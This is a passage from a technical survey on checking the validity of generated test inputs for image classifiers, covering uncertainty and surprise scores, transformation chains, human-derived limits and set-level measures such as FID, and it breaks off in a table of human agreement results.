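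They tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data and set each cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed. With maximum softmax probability, entropy and two related scores, over 60% of the foreign images also passed, averaged over all settings. On pictures of striped textures, which resemble the random texture that any validator should reject, every score they tried did about as well as guessing.

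Li and colleagues extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so all versions of the network would agree on every input. Mutual information would then be zero even for an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. To illustrate this, they trained a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a larger network. As they added training data, detection of foreign inputs worsened and approached that of a network with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

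The argument is most convincing for small models like this final layer, whose few weights the data can determine completely. A large network can fit the same training images with many different sets of weights, and the resulting predictions may still differ on foreign images even with much more data. But they would differ only in the labels they assign, and every version of the network can give an aeroplane the same wrong label, in which case a validator would accept the image.

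### Uncertainty about good tests

Uncertainty is also often high on inputs that a tester should keep, such as the ordinary but difficult digits among the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy.

Ambiguous or crowded images have a similar effect. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label can be correct. Li and colleagues found that networks are much more uncertain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. They are in-distribution, since they come from the same collection as the training data, but in the same study softmax-based scores separated them from out-of-distribution photographs with an AUC of only about 0.6.

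The way a test generator searches can also add uncertainty. The search that Maryam and colleagues used stops as soon as the classifier's top class changes. If it stops at shares of 0.48 for "5" and 0.52 for "6", the entropy is almost 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The stopping rule can produce this high entropy whether the image is a clear 5 or a smear. An uncertainty filter would then reject most of what the generator finds. A search that continued until the wrong class had a share of 0.99 would produce images that pass the filter, but they would not necessarily be more valid.

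### How well uncertainty predicts errors

Weiss and Tonella compared the main methods as supervisors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet, with both ordinary and corrupted images. The study used 246 trained networks and more than three billion predictions. It covered single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of up to 50 networks, and Flipout, a method that learns a probability distribution for each weight.

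They scored each method by the harmonic mean of two quantities:

$$S_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{\Delta}},$$

where $A$ is the network's accuracy on the inputs that the supervisor accepts and $\Delta$ is the share of inputs it accepts. A supervisor does well if it removes many errors while rejecting few inputs.

No method was best in every case. One study ranked 15 combinations of method and score on the three datasets for which all the networks were trained as part of the study. An average rank of 1 would mean first place every time. Ensembles ranked best, averaging 2.83 with the variation ratio, which is the share of networks whose preferred class differs from the overall answer. The maximum softmax probability of a single network averaged 6.22, ahead of the ensemble's mutual information at 7.61. Flipout was worst, with average ranks above 12. Mutual information may have ranked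 lower because it excludes ambiguity by design, and ambiguity also causes errors.

About 20 passes or networks were enough for most scores, and changing the share of units set to zero had little effect on Monte Carlo dropout. All the methods raised accuracy on the accepted inputs, usually by a lot. Weiss and Tonella therefore recommend always using a supervisor, and using an ensemble if there is enough computing power.

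### The circularity problem

Their success at finding errors is what makes these scores dangerous as test filters. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a generator produces 900 digits, all of them valid and correctly labelled, and that the network gets 90 wrong. A filter then rejects the images on which the network is most uncertain:

| | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
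| Before filtering | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Rejected | 180 | 60 | 33% |
| Accepted | 720 | 30 | 4.2% |

The measured failure rate falls from 10% to 4.2%, although the filter has removed no invalid inputs. The reasoning is circular because the tested network's own uncertainty helps determine which of its failures count.

The effect is even larger in Weiss and Tonella's results. They set a cut-off to reject about 10% of the ordinary images that a network classified correctly. On the normal MNIST test set, filtering by maximum softmax probability accepted 88% of the digits and raised the accuracy from 97% to a figure that rounds to 100%. Out of 10,000 digits, that means about 300 errors before filtering and at most about 45 afterwards. These were real handwritten digits, and only a few are unreadable.

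On corrupted MNIST digits, the same filter accepted 49% of the images and raised the accuracy from 76% to 96%, which means it removed about nine in ten failures. Weiss and colleagues describe such corruptions as realistic and label-preserving, so most of the failures it removed were probably real. A tester who reported only the filtered result would give a failure rate of 4% instead of 24%.

Filtering also makes it hard to compare networks, because each network's uncertainty determines which tests it gets. If a network handles digits on grey backgrounds badly and is uncertain about them, the filter removes them and hides the weakness, while the same digits stay in the tests for a network that handles them well and is confident. Li and colleagues note that designers build networks so that their outputs don't change when, for example, an object moves within the picture. A network's uncertainty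 reveals less about such changes the better this design works.

Some test prioritisers use these scores to rank unlabelled inputs so that people see likely failures early. DeepGini, for example, ranks by $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is high when the softmax probabilities are spread across classes, so the images it ranks highest are the ones an uncertainty filter would discard.

The same problem can affect the data used to evaluate supervisors. Weiss and colleagues criticise an earlier set of ambiguous digits because its creators selected the images with two methods for predicting misclassifications. Those images could be unusually easy for a supervisor that works in a similar way, or unusually hard for one that works differently.

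As with classifier features, taking the uncertainty from a separate network reduces the circularity but may not remove it. A tester can also have a person look at a random sample of the rejected inputs. In the invented example, if all 20 sampled digits were readable, that would be strong evidence that the filter was mostly removing good tests.

### Surprise adequacy

Another way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to compare what happens inside the network with what happened on the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, record the outputs of a network's neurons as a vector $\alpha(x)$ and measure how unusual it is. They propose two versions:

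$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(\alpha(x)), \qquad \mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}.$$

LSA, the likelihood-based version, is a density score for neuron outputs instead of pixels. It estimates the density $\hat{f}$ from the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$. DSA, the distance-based version, divides the distance from $x$ to $x_a$ by the distance from $x_a$ to $x_b$, where $x_a$ is the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as $x$, and $x_b$ is the training input from another class nearest to $x_a$. If an altered 5 is 3 units from the nearest training 5, and that training 5 is 10 units from the nearest digit of another class, the altered 5 has a DSA of 0.3. A texture 15 units from the same training 5 would have a DSA of 1.5.

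Kim and colleagues intended surprise as a guide for choosing tests, not as a filter. They argue that a good test should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", since an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Their coverage measure divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper bound $U$ into equal sections and counts the sections that contain at least one test. The tester chooses $U$, and so in effect decides which inputs are too surprising to count.

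Surprise adequacy shares some weaknesses with uncertainty scores. Kim and colleagues expected surprising inputs to be harder to classify. If they are, rejecting them also removes true failures. The network may also lack the features needed to tell a foreign image from a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537.

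Larger networks are better at distinguishing familiar photographs from foreign ones, but performance improves slowly with size. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, a classifier trained on examples of both kinds stayed below an AUC of 0.95. A real validator would do worse, because it has no foreign examples to learn from.

### Which detectors catch which inputs

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors on four kinds of unusual input. They trained four network architectures on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, five times each, and included ambiguous images in the training data so that ambiguous test images would be in-distribution. The "invalid" inputs were clothing shown to digit classifiers and digits shown to clothing classifiers. These are the AUC values for separating each kind from ordinary images, with MNIST first and FashionMNIST second:

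| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Mutual information, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of 20 | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
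| Surprise by Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Softmax entropy detects ambiguous images very well and the other kinds only moderately. The surprise measures detect the other kinds better than ambiguous ones. They often rate ambiguous images as less surprising than ordinary ones, which is reasonable here because the networks had seen similar images in training. A surprise measure is therefore a better choice than softmax entropy for removing foreign images while keeping ambiguous ones.

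Mutual information separates the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly than the theory suggests. On MNIST, mutual information computed with Monte Carlo dropout detected ambiguous digits better than it detected images of clothing. The ambiguous digit in the worked example had a mutual information of exactly zero, but in practice different versions of a network rarely assign exactly the same probabilities.

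The adversarial results depend on the attack. A weak attack stops as soon as the network makes an error, which leaves the softmax shares close together and the image easy to detect. According to Weiss and colleagues, a stronger attack could raise the wrong class's share to nearly 100%, which would make the softmax scores useless. Attackers could also target surprise measures or VAEs, though this would be harder.

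The VAE found clothing among digits almost perfectly but did no better than guessing at finding digits among clothing. Weiss and colleagues explain this much as Riccio and Tonella explained the VAEs that accepted every ImageNet picture. The performance of the surprise measures fell much less when finding digits among clothing, so they seem safer when the training images are complex. DSA is slow because it searches the training set for neighbours, and the surprise measure based on Mahalanobis distance is faster.

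The comparison between corrupted and invalid inputs matters most for validating generated tests. A supervisor should flag both, since both lead to errors, but a tester looking for recognisable inputs wants to keep a noisy 5 and reject a shoe. A high AUC on corrupted images is therefore a disadvantage for the tester. The experiment compared each kind only with ordinary images, so it doesn't show how well any score separates a noisy digit from a shoe.

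## Judging a transformation or a whole test set

The checks described so far evaluate one input at a time. Testers often also have to judge whether a transformation such as "rotate by 10 degrees, then blur" is safe to apply to every image they collect, or whether a finished test set resembles real data.

### From accepted images to an accepted transformation

Suppose a tester blurs 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 from each class, and an automated validator accepts 920 of them. This doesn't settle whether the blur is valid, because no rule sets how many images must pass. If the validator also rejects 5% of ordinary digits, about 50 of the 80 rejections may be false alarms. The other 30 may come from all ten classes, or they may all be 8s whose loops the blur has closed. In the second case, the blur ruins 30% of the 8s and leaves the other digits readable.

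The effect of a transformation also depends on the image. Hu, Salay and colleagues note in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) that brightening makes objects harder to see in an already bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Transformations can also interact. For example, a blur that leaves a full-sized 8 readable may fill in the loops of an 8 that an earlier step has shrunk.

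Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021) argue in *HOMRS* that human assessment, distance from the seed and VAE scores apply to single images and do not establish when a whole transformation is invalid. Their tool, the High Order Metamorphic Relations Selector, builds chains of metamorphic relations that cause many errors. It assesses each chain by the network's certainty across all the images the chain produces.

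### How HOMRS searches for chains

The tester supplies a trained network, a list of basic transformations with permitted ranges, and a calibration set of real images. In the experiments, the list contained rotation by up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels, scaling by up to 10%, slight shearing, blur and increased contrast. The search then works as follows:

1. The program creates 50 candidate sets, each with up to five chains. A chain applies up to three basic transformations in order.
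2. It applies every chain to a random sample containing 10% of the calibration images and scores each candidate set on three objectives.
3. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II lets the candidates swap chains and mutate. A mutation changes a parameter such as the angle, or removes or replaces a transformation.
4. The algorithm returns the Pareto front, which contains the sets that no other candidate beats on one objective without doing worse on another.
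5. The program draws a new sample that includes images on which these chains made the network most uncertain, and restarts the search from the current front. It runs five rounds in all.

The first objective is coverage, measured either as neuron coverage or with distance-based surprise adequacy. The second is to keep the chains in a set from activating the network in similar ways, which also discourages unnecessary chains. The third is the kill ratio,

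$$KR = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} B(x),$$

where $T$ is the set of seeds and $B(x)$ is 1 if at least one chain changes the network's answer on $x$, and 0 otherwise. If two chains change the answers on the same 40 of 100 seeds, the kill ratio is 40%, not 80%.

The kill ratio requires no labels, but it counts every changed answer as a network error. A chain that turned 4s into 9s would therefore score very well. To guard against this, HOMRS has the tester choose transformations and ranges that should preserve the label, and the program rejects chains that make the network too uncertain.

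### The uncertainty profile and its lower bound

An uncertainty profile gives the share of images in a set on which the network's certainty exceeds a threshold $t$, for each $t$ between 0 and 1. Tambon and colleagues define certainty as one minus the uncertainty they estimate with Monte Carlo dropout. If a chain produces 200 images and the certainty exceeds 0.9 on 130 of them, its profile at 0.9 is 65%.

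To decide which profiles are acceptable, they compute two for reference. One comes from the unaltered calibration images, which are valid, and the other from images with so much noise that they are almost meaningless. A plain average of the two profiles would be a natural dividing line, but it would require the network to be almost certain about a large share of the images. Tambon and colleagues considered this too strict for a lower bound, which should describe the least valid transformation that a tester would still accept. They therefore shift the weight towards the noisy images as $t$ rises:

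$$C(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((1 - t^3)\,u + (1 + t^3)\,l\big),$$

where $u$ is the share of clean images with certainty above $t$ and $l$ is the same share for noisy images. Suppose that at $t = 0.9$ these shares are 90% and 20%. Since $0.9^3 = 0.729$,

$$C(0.9) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.271 \times 90\% + 1.729 \times 20\%) \approx 29.5\%.$$

A chain then needs certainty above 0.9 on at least 29.5% of its images, whereas the plain average would require 55%. With invented shares for two more thresholds, the bound changes like this:

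| Threshold $t$ | Clean images above $t$ | Noisy images above $t$ | Plain average | Bound $C(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 29.5% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 6.0% |

At high thresholds, a chain only has to do slightly better than noise. At $t = 1$, the formula reduces to $l$, so the clean images have no influence.

Tambon and colleagues chose the exponent 3 by trial and error, and this choice can affect whether a chain passes. In the example at $t = 0.9$, an exponent of 1 gives a bound of 23.5% and an exponent of 10 gives 42.8%. A chain whose profile is 35% at that point would pass with an exponent of 1 or 3 and fail with an exponent of 10.

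As evidence for their bound, Tambon and colleagues plotted two more profiles for the MNIST network. Images from unrelated collections fell below the bound, and adversarial images, which they consider valid, lay above it. They made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever increases the network's error. The bound separates one kind of clearly foreign image from one kind of attack. Many other curves between the two profiles would also separate them, so the result doesn't favour an exponent of 3. The researchers say that the threshold needs more validation and a firmer theoretical basis.

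### What the chains found

Tambon and colleagues ran HOMRS ten times on each of two networks, LeNet-5 for MNIST and VGG-19 for SVHN, and compared the results with 30 randomly chosen sets of chains. These are the average kill ratios when neuron coverage was the first objective:

| Network | Random chains, calibration images | HOMRS chains, calibration images | HOMRS chains, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
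| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 20.6% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 (SVHN) | 18.5% | 43.5% | 41.3% |

The chains worked about as well on test images that the search had not used. A tester can therefore search once and apply the chains to any number of new images from the same source, while tools such as DLFuzz have to search again for every seed. On the SVHN network, HOMRS took about 18,000 seconds, and DLFuzz took about 60,000 seconds for 500 seeds. But from those seeds DLFuzz produced 1,272 images that changed the network's answer, compared with 391 for HOMRS. On MNIST, HOMRS produced 825 such images and DLFuzz produced 134.

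Neuron coverage hardly differed between HOMRS and random chains (82.9% and 80.9% on MNIST), so it is a poor predictor of how many errors a test set will find.

The kill ratio on MNIST is surprisingly high. LeNet-5 classified 99% of ordinary test digits correctly, but for more than three-quarters of them, at least one of five chains of mild transformations changed its answer. The network may be that fragile, or some chains may have damaged the digits. Tambon and colleagues did not ask people to label any of the transformed images, so we can't tell from their study how many of the changed answers are true failures.

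Their results show that poor transformations can inflate the kill ratio. On MNIST, three random sets contained a chain whose profile fell below the bound, and these had the highest kill ratios of all the random sets. Setting the search to include fewer uncertain images in each sample also tended to raise the kill ratio, but it lowered the profiles, sometimes below the bound.

Because the profile comes from the tested network, HOMRS is circular in the same way as other uncertainty checks, and it may reject a blur that would have exposed a weakness. This is less of a problem than with a filter on single images, because once a chain passes, the tester keeps all its images, including those on which the network is uncertain.

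A good profile also doesn't show that a chain preserves labels, since the network may have high confidence in its label for a 6 that a rotation has turned into a 9. The 10-degree limit on rotation rules this out, so HOMRS depends on the ranges the tester chose beforehand to preserve labels.

### When the profile and the VAE disagree

Tambon and colleagues also computed profiles for images from three other generators, each starting from 500 seeds. The profile for DeepXplore's images fell below the bound on both datasets. DLFuzz's profile fell partly below it on MNIST but stayed above it on SVHN. The third generator was Dola and colleagues' VAE-guided version of DeepXplore. The VAE had accepted all of this generator's images, but their profile lay far below the bound on both datasets.

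The checks also disagreed in the other direction on the adversarial MNIST images. The VAE rejected over 90% of them, although their profile lay above the bound. Tambon and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty can be a more effective check on validity, because it reflects what the tested network has learned about its task.

The VAE's result for the adversarial images is reasonable if "valid" means in-distribution. FGSM can leave faint marks on the black background, which sharply lower the VAE's score even when people can still read the digit.

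The low profile of the VAE-guided images may be due more to how the generator searches than to whether the images are valid. The search stops at the first accepted error, so many of the images should lie close to the network's decision boundary, where certainty is low. HOMRS transforms every seed, and its profile includes the images that the network still classifies correctly. A profile of mostly failing images will tend to be lower than a profile of all transformed images, even if people can read both sets equally well. A fairer comparison would use only the failing images from each tool.

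To find out which check is better, people would have to label a sample of the images on which the two disagree.

### Using people's performance as the limit

Hu and colleagues base their limit on how far an image can be transformed on people instead of the network. They argue that if a change doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. A transformation is a fair test until people's performance starts to fall.

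The rule needs a common scale for the size of a change, since the same parameter can affect two photographs very differently. Hu and colleagues use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a measure that estimates how much visual information an altered image keeps. They define the visual change between an original $x$ and an altered image $x'$ as

$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

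They used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision, to help choose transformations. Defocus blur, for example, corresponds to a badly focused camera. Using the checklist keeps the tests roughly realistic as well as recognisable.

About 2,000 people took part through a crowdsourcing platform. They saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it showed a car. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five people judging each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much the image had visibly changed and used a statistical test to find the level of change at which performance dropped significantly.

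They did this for two kinds of performance. One is accuracy, and the other is how often people gave an altered image the same answer as its original. These are some of the limits on $\Delta_v$:

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
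| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

People tolerated far more blur than colour change on this scale, so a single limit for all transformations would be wrong for most of them. The limits also depend on the dataset. CIFAR-10 pictures are already blurry, and people tolerated much less additional compression on them. Hu and colleagues warn against transferring a limit to a different kind of image. Within ImageNet, random subsets containing 60% of the images gave similar results. The limits for contrast are still odd, because on ImageNet people's answers changed long before their accuracy fell, while on CIFAR-10 their accuracy fell first. I would treat the individual values as rough estimates.

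Each limit sets a requirement for the network. The network must be at least as accurate on images altered within the first limit as it is on the originals. Its answers must stay as consistent within the second limit as they are under minimal changes, and a tester can check this second requirement without labels.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail with only a small drop in accuracy. ResNet50, a common ImageNet classifier, was 99.53% accurate on the original images and 99.08% accurate with added noise. The drop was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it could easily be due to chance. ResNet50 still failed because the upper limit of the estimate, $0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \approx 1.45$ points, had to be zero or less.

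ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of corrupted photographs, covers a smaller range of noise, blur and frost than people can tolerate, but a larger range of brightness. A network could therefore do well on the benchmark's noisy images and still fail on stronger noise that people can handle.

This approach avoids the circularity of HOMRS because the tested network does not influence which changes count as fair. But it needs new answers from people for each combination of task, image source and transformation, and the published limits only cover telling cars from other things. A limit also describes average performance, so some images within it may be unreadable and some outside it may be clear.

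It also does not directly cover "rotate by 10 degrees, then blur". VIF suits changes such as noise, blur, contrast and colour, which leave objects where they are. Rotation moves almost every pixel, so VIF could indicate a large change in a picture that people can still read easily. Only blur and contrast, of the six transformations in the HOMRS experiments, fit the definition. A tester could still run the same experiment with the angle and the amount of blur as the scale, and look for the combinations at which people begin to make mistakes.

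### Comparing a whole set with real data

Checks on single images also miss faults in a test set as a whole. A thousand copies of one clearly written 5 would pass every check but test almost nothing. Researchers who build image generators have the same problem, and they measure both fidelity, which is how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and diversity, which is how much of the variety in the real data they cover.

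The most widely used measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), combines both in one number. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. One passes the real and the generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and records the outputs of its last pooling layer as features. The distance then depends only on the mean vectors $m_r$ and $m_g$ and the covariance matrices $C_r$ and $C_g$ of the real and generated features:

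$$d^2 = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this becomes

$$d^2 = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the real feature follows $N(0, 1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generated feature follows $N(1, 4)$. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so $d^2 = (0 - 1)^2 + (1 - 2)^2 = 2$.

The formula treats the features as normally distributed, and it can miss large differences if they aren't. For example, a coin flip that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, so its distance from $N(0, 1)$ is exactly 0. Yet about 68% of the values from the normal distribution lie between −1 and +1, and the coin flip never produces any of these. A generator that produced only two kinds of image could in principle get a perfect score.

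FID also changes little when only a few images are bad. Suppose that 99% of generated values follow $N(0, 1)$ and 1% are absurd, with a value of 5. The mean rises to 0.05 and the standard deviation to about 1.11, which gives a $d^2$ of only 0.015. In the original experiments, the distance rose steadily with the amount of noise, blur or foreign images, so it can detect damage that affects much of a set, but it is no use for finding one meaningless image in a hundred.

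### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Other methods measure fidelity and diversity separately, as precision and recall. A common way to compute precision is to draw a sphere around each real image in feature space, with a radius that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn in the same way around the generated images.

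Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, show that a single outlier can spoil both measures, because its neighbours are far away and its sphere is huge. They propose two replacements that use only the spheres around real images:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i].$$

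Here $B_i$ is the sphere around the $i$-th of $N$ real images, $Y_j$ is the $j$-th of $M$ generated images, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Density counts how many spheres contain each generated image, so it is higher when generated images fall in regions where real ones are common. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image.

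An example with one feature shows the difference. Let the real values be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let $k = 2$. The sphere around the outlier at 10 runs from 2 to 18. A generator that produces 5.5, 9, 12 and 15 misses the main group of real values, but all its values fall inside that one sphere.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision | 100% |
| Recall | 100% |
| Density | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 20% |

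Recall is perfect because the generated values are so far apart that their spheres cover all the real ones. Coverage is 20% because only the outlier's sphere contains a generated value.

When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision and recall were only 0.68 and 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. Density can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage.

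All these measures depend on the features. Naeem and colleagues trained a generator on MNIST that produced good-looking digits. The density of these digits was 0.047 with features from a network trained on ImageNet, but 0.491 with features from a network with random weights. A network trained on photographs may not have suitable features for small grey digits. FID normally uses ImageNet features too, so its values on MNIST are suspect for the same reason.

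Later papers found problems with density and coverage too. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six fidelity measures and six diversity measures on simple cases with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. In some high-dimensional cases density rose to around 200, although identical distributions give a value of about 1. None of the 12 measures properly detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. A generated test set can differ from real data in this way, for example if only the background colour has changed.

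Räisä and colleagues conclude that such measures may help to rank generators but can't show whether a particular set is good enough, which is what a tester wants to know. They also found that dataset size affects all the measures, and still affects many of them at around 10,000 examples. Generated test sets are often much smaller. The inventors of FID used 50,000 generated images. FID uses a layer with 2,048 outputs, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred failures.

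Another approach is to train a new classifier on the generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. Räisä and colleagues count the accuracy of models trained on synthetic data among the measures of direct practical interest. This method tests the labels, which FID and density ignore. If a generator turns many 4s into 9s and keeps the label "4", the new classifier will learn to confuse the two and do worse on real digits. But you can't tell from low accuracy which images are at fault. The set may simply contain too few ordinary examples to learn from, which is normal for a test set full of difficult cases.

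### Why a set of failures never looks like real data

Test generators keep the inputs that the network gets wrong. This selection makes the resulting set differ from real data, even if every input in it is real.

Suppose that one feature follows $N(0, 1)$ in the real data and that the network errs exactly when it exceeds 2, which happens for about 2.3% of inputs. A tester who collects only those inputs gets a set with a mean of about 2.37 and a standard deviation of about 0.34. Its distance from the full data is

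$$d^2 \approx 2.37^2 + (1 - 0.34)^2 \approx 6.1,$$

three times the distance between $N(0, 1)$ and $N(1, 4)$. Its coverage would also be low, because the set contains nothing from the region where most real inputs lie. Yet these are all genuine inputs and genuine errors, and they show exactly where the network is weak.

A tester who chose the test set with the smallest FID would therefore favour sets with a low proportion of failures. It makes more sense to apply set-level measures before the selection, to everything that a generator or transformation produces. If that output resembles real data, an unusual set of failures is more likely to reflect the network's weaknesses. But a search that follows the network's errors from the start produces no unselected output to measure, so the tester could instead compare the failures it finds with real inputs that the network gets wrong, if there are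 enough of them.

### Trading variety for validity

Some generators have a setting that controls how far their images may stray from the typical. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied such a setting, known as truncation, in StyleGAN2, a type of GAN. It moves each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \leq 1.$$

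Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the vectors unchanged, while $\psi = 0.6$ keeps 60% of each vector's distance from the average. Lower values usually make the images more realistic and more alike. If the vectors had a single element that followed $N(0, 1)$, truncation with $\psi = 0.6$ would reduce the standard deviation to 0.6 and give a $d^2$ of 0.16. No single value would look unusual, so a validator that checks one input at a time would not detect the lost variety.

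The experiments used a test generator called Mimicry. It blends the latent vector of one class with that of a rival class and looks for the smallest blend that changes the classifier's answer. The search also requires the blended image to stay close to the unblended one. For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 such images, and two assessors decided whether each was still a valid example of its original class. They measured diversity as the average LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, between pairs of accepted images. Each cell gives the number of accepted images out of 25, followed by the diversity:

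| Setting | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 / 0.194 | 23 / 0.240 | 13 / 0.424 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 16 / 0.215 | 25 / 0.173 | 16 / 0.400 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 / 0.152 | 24 / 0.166 | 17 / 0.383 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 17 / 0.143 | 25 / 0.170 | 16 / 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15 / 0.252 | 22 / 0.214 | 13 / 0.421 |

On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 raised the number of accepted images from 11 to 20 and lowered their diversity by about a fifth. Both effects were weaker on CIFAR-10. On FashionMNIST, nearly all the images were acceptable without truncation, so truncation mostly reduced their diversity.

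Merabishvili and colleagues recommend values around 0.6, but 25 images per setting are too few to locate the best value. If assessors accept 20 of 25, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 91%. The decline from 20 to 17 at $\psi = 0.5$ could therefore be chance. The MNIST diversity figures are also based on as few as 11 images.

The adaptive setting lowers $\psi$ for each seed only until the classifier recognises the image with enough confidence. It produced the most varied MNIST images and tried 161 seeds to get 15 accepted images, while the fixed setting of 0.6 tried 455 to get 20. The study calls the resulting 9.3% and 4.4% "fault rates", but they measure the share of seeds that yield a confirmed failure, not how often the classifier errs on valid images. The adaptive setting also uses the tested classifier to choose seeds, so a digit that the classifier never recognises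 confidently can't become a seed, however clear it is to a person.

Truncation sometimes reduces variety without improving validity. When Naeem and colleagues applied a similar restriction to a VAE trained on MNIST, coverage, which measures variety, fell from 0.411 to 0.291, while density, which measures realism, stayed almost the same, at 0.208 and 0.205.

Lowering $\psi$ can also uncover errors without any blending. Merabishvili and colleagues lowered it step by step until the classifier changed its answer. At $\psi = 1$, the assessors could not read one MNIST image, but the classifier gave the expected answer. At $\psi = 0.55$, they could read the digit, but the classifier got it wrong.

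## How well automated checks agree with people

Testers can check an automated validator by asking people to label the same images. Riccio and Tonella say they were the first to do this for several kinds of generator. They found that two VAE-based validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which they call a good match. But a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people on about 90%.

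### Five generators, two validators and 220 people

The study covered DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and a fifth generator, Feature Perturbations, which alters the outputs of a GAN's early layers. Each produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all with "5" as the expected label. For ImageNet, every generator except DeepJanus produced 20 images with "pizza" as the expected label. The tested classifier got all 1,080 images wrong.

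Riccio and Tonella had every image judged by DAIV and SelfOracle and by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. DAIV and SelfOracle reject images that their VAEs model poorly. Riccio and Tonella admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and put one obvious image into each survey as an attention check. Two people answered each of the 110 surveys, which contained about ten generated images each. An image counted as valid if both people chose a label and as invalid if both chose the option for "none of these". If they disagreed, Riccio and Tonella left the image out of the comparison.

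All the figures in this table are percentages:

| Dataset and generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Both people agree | Valid, if they agree | Label kept, if valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 93 | 81 | 92 |
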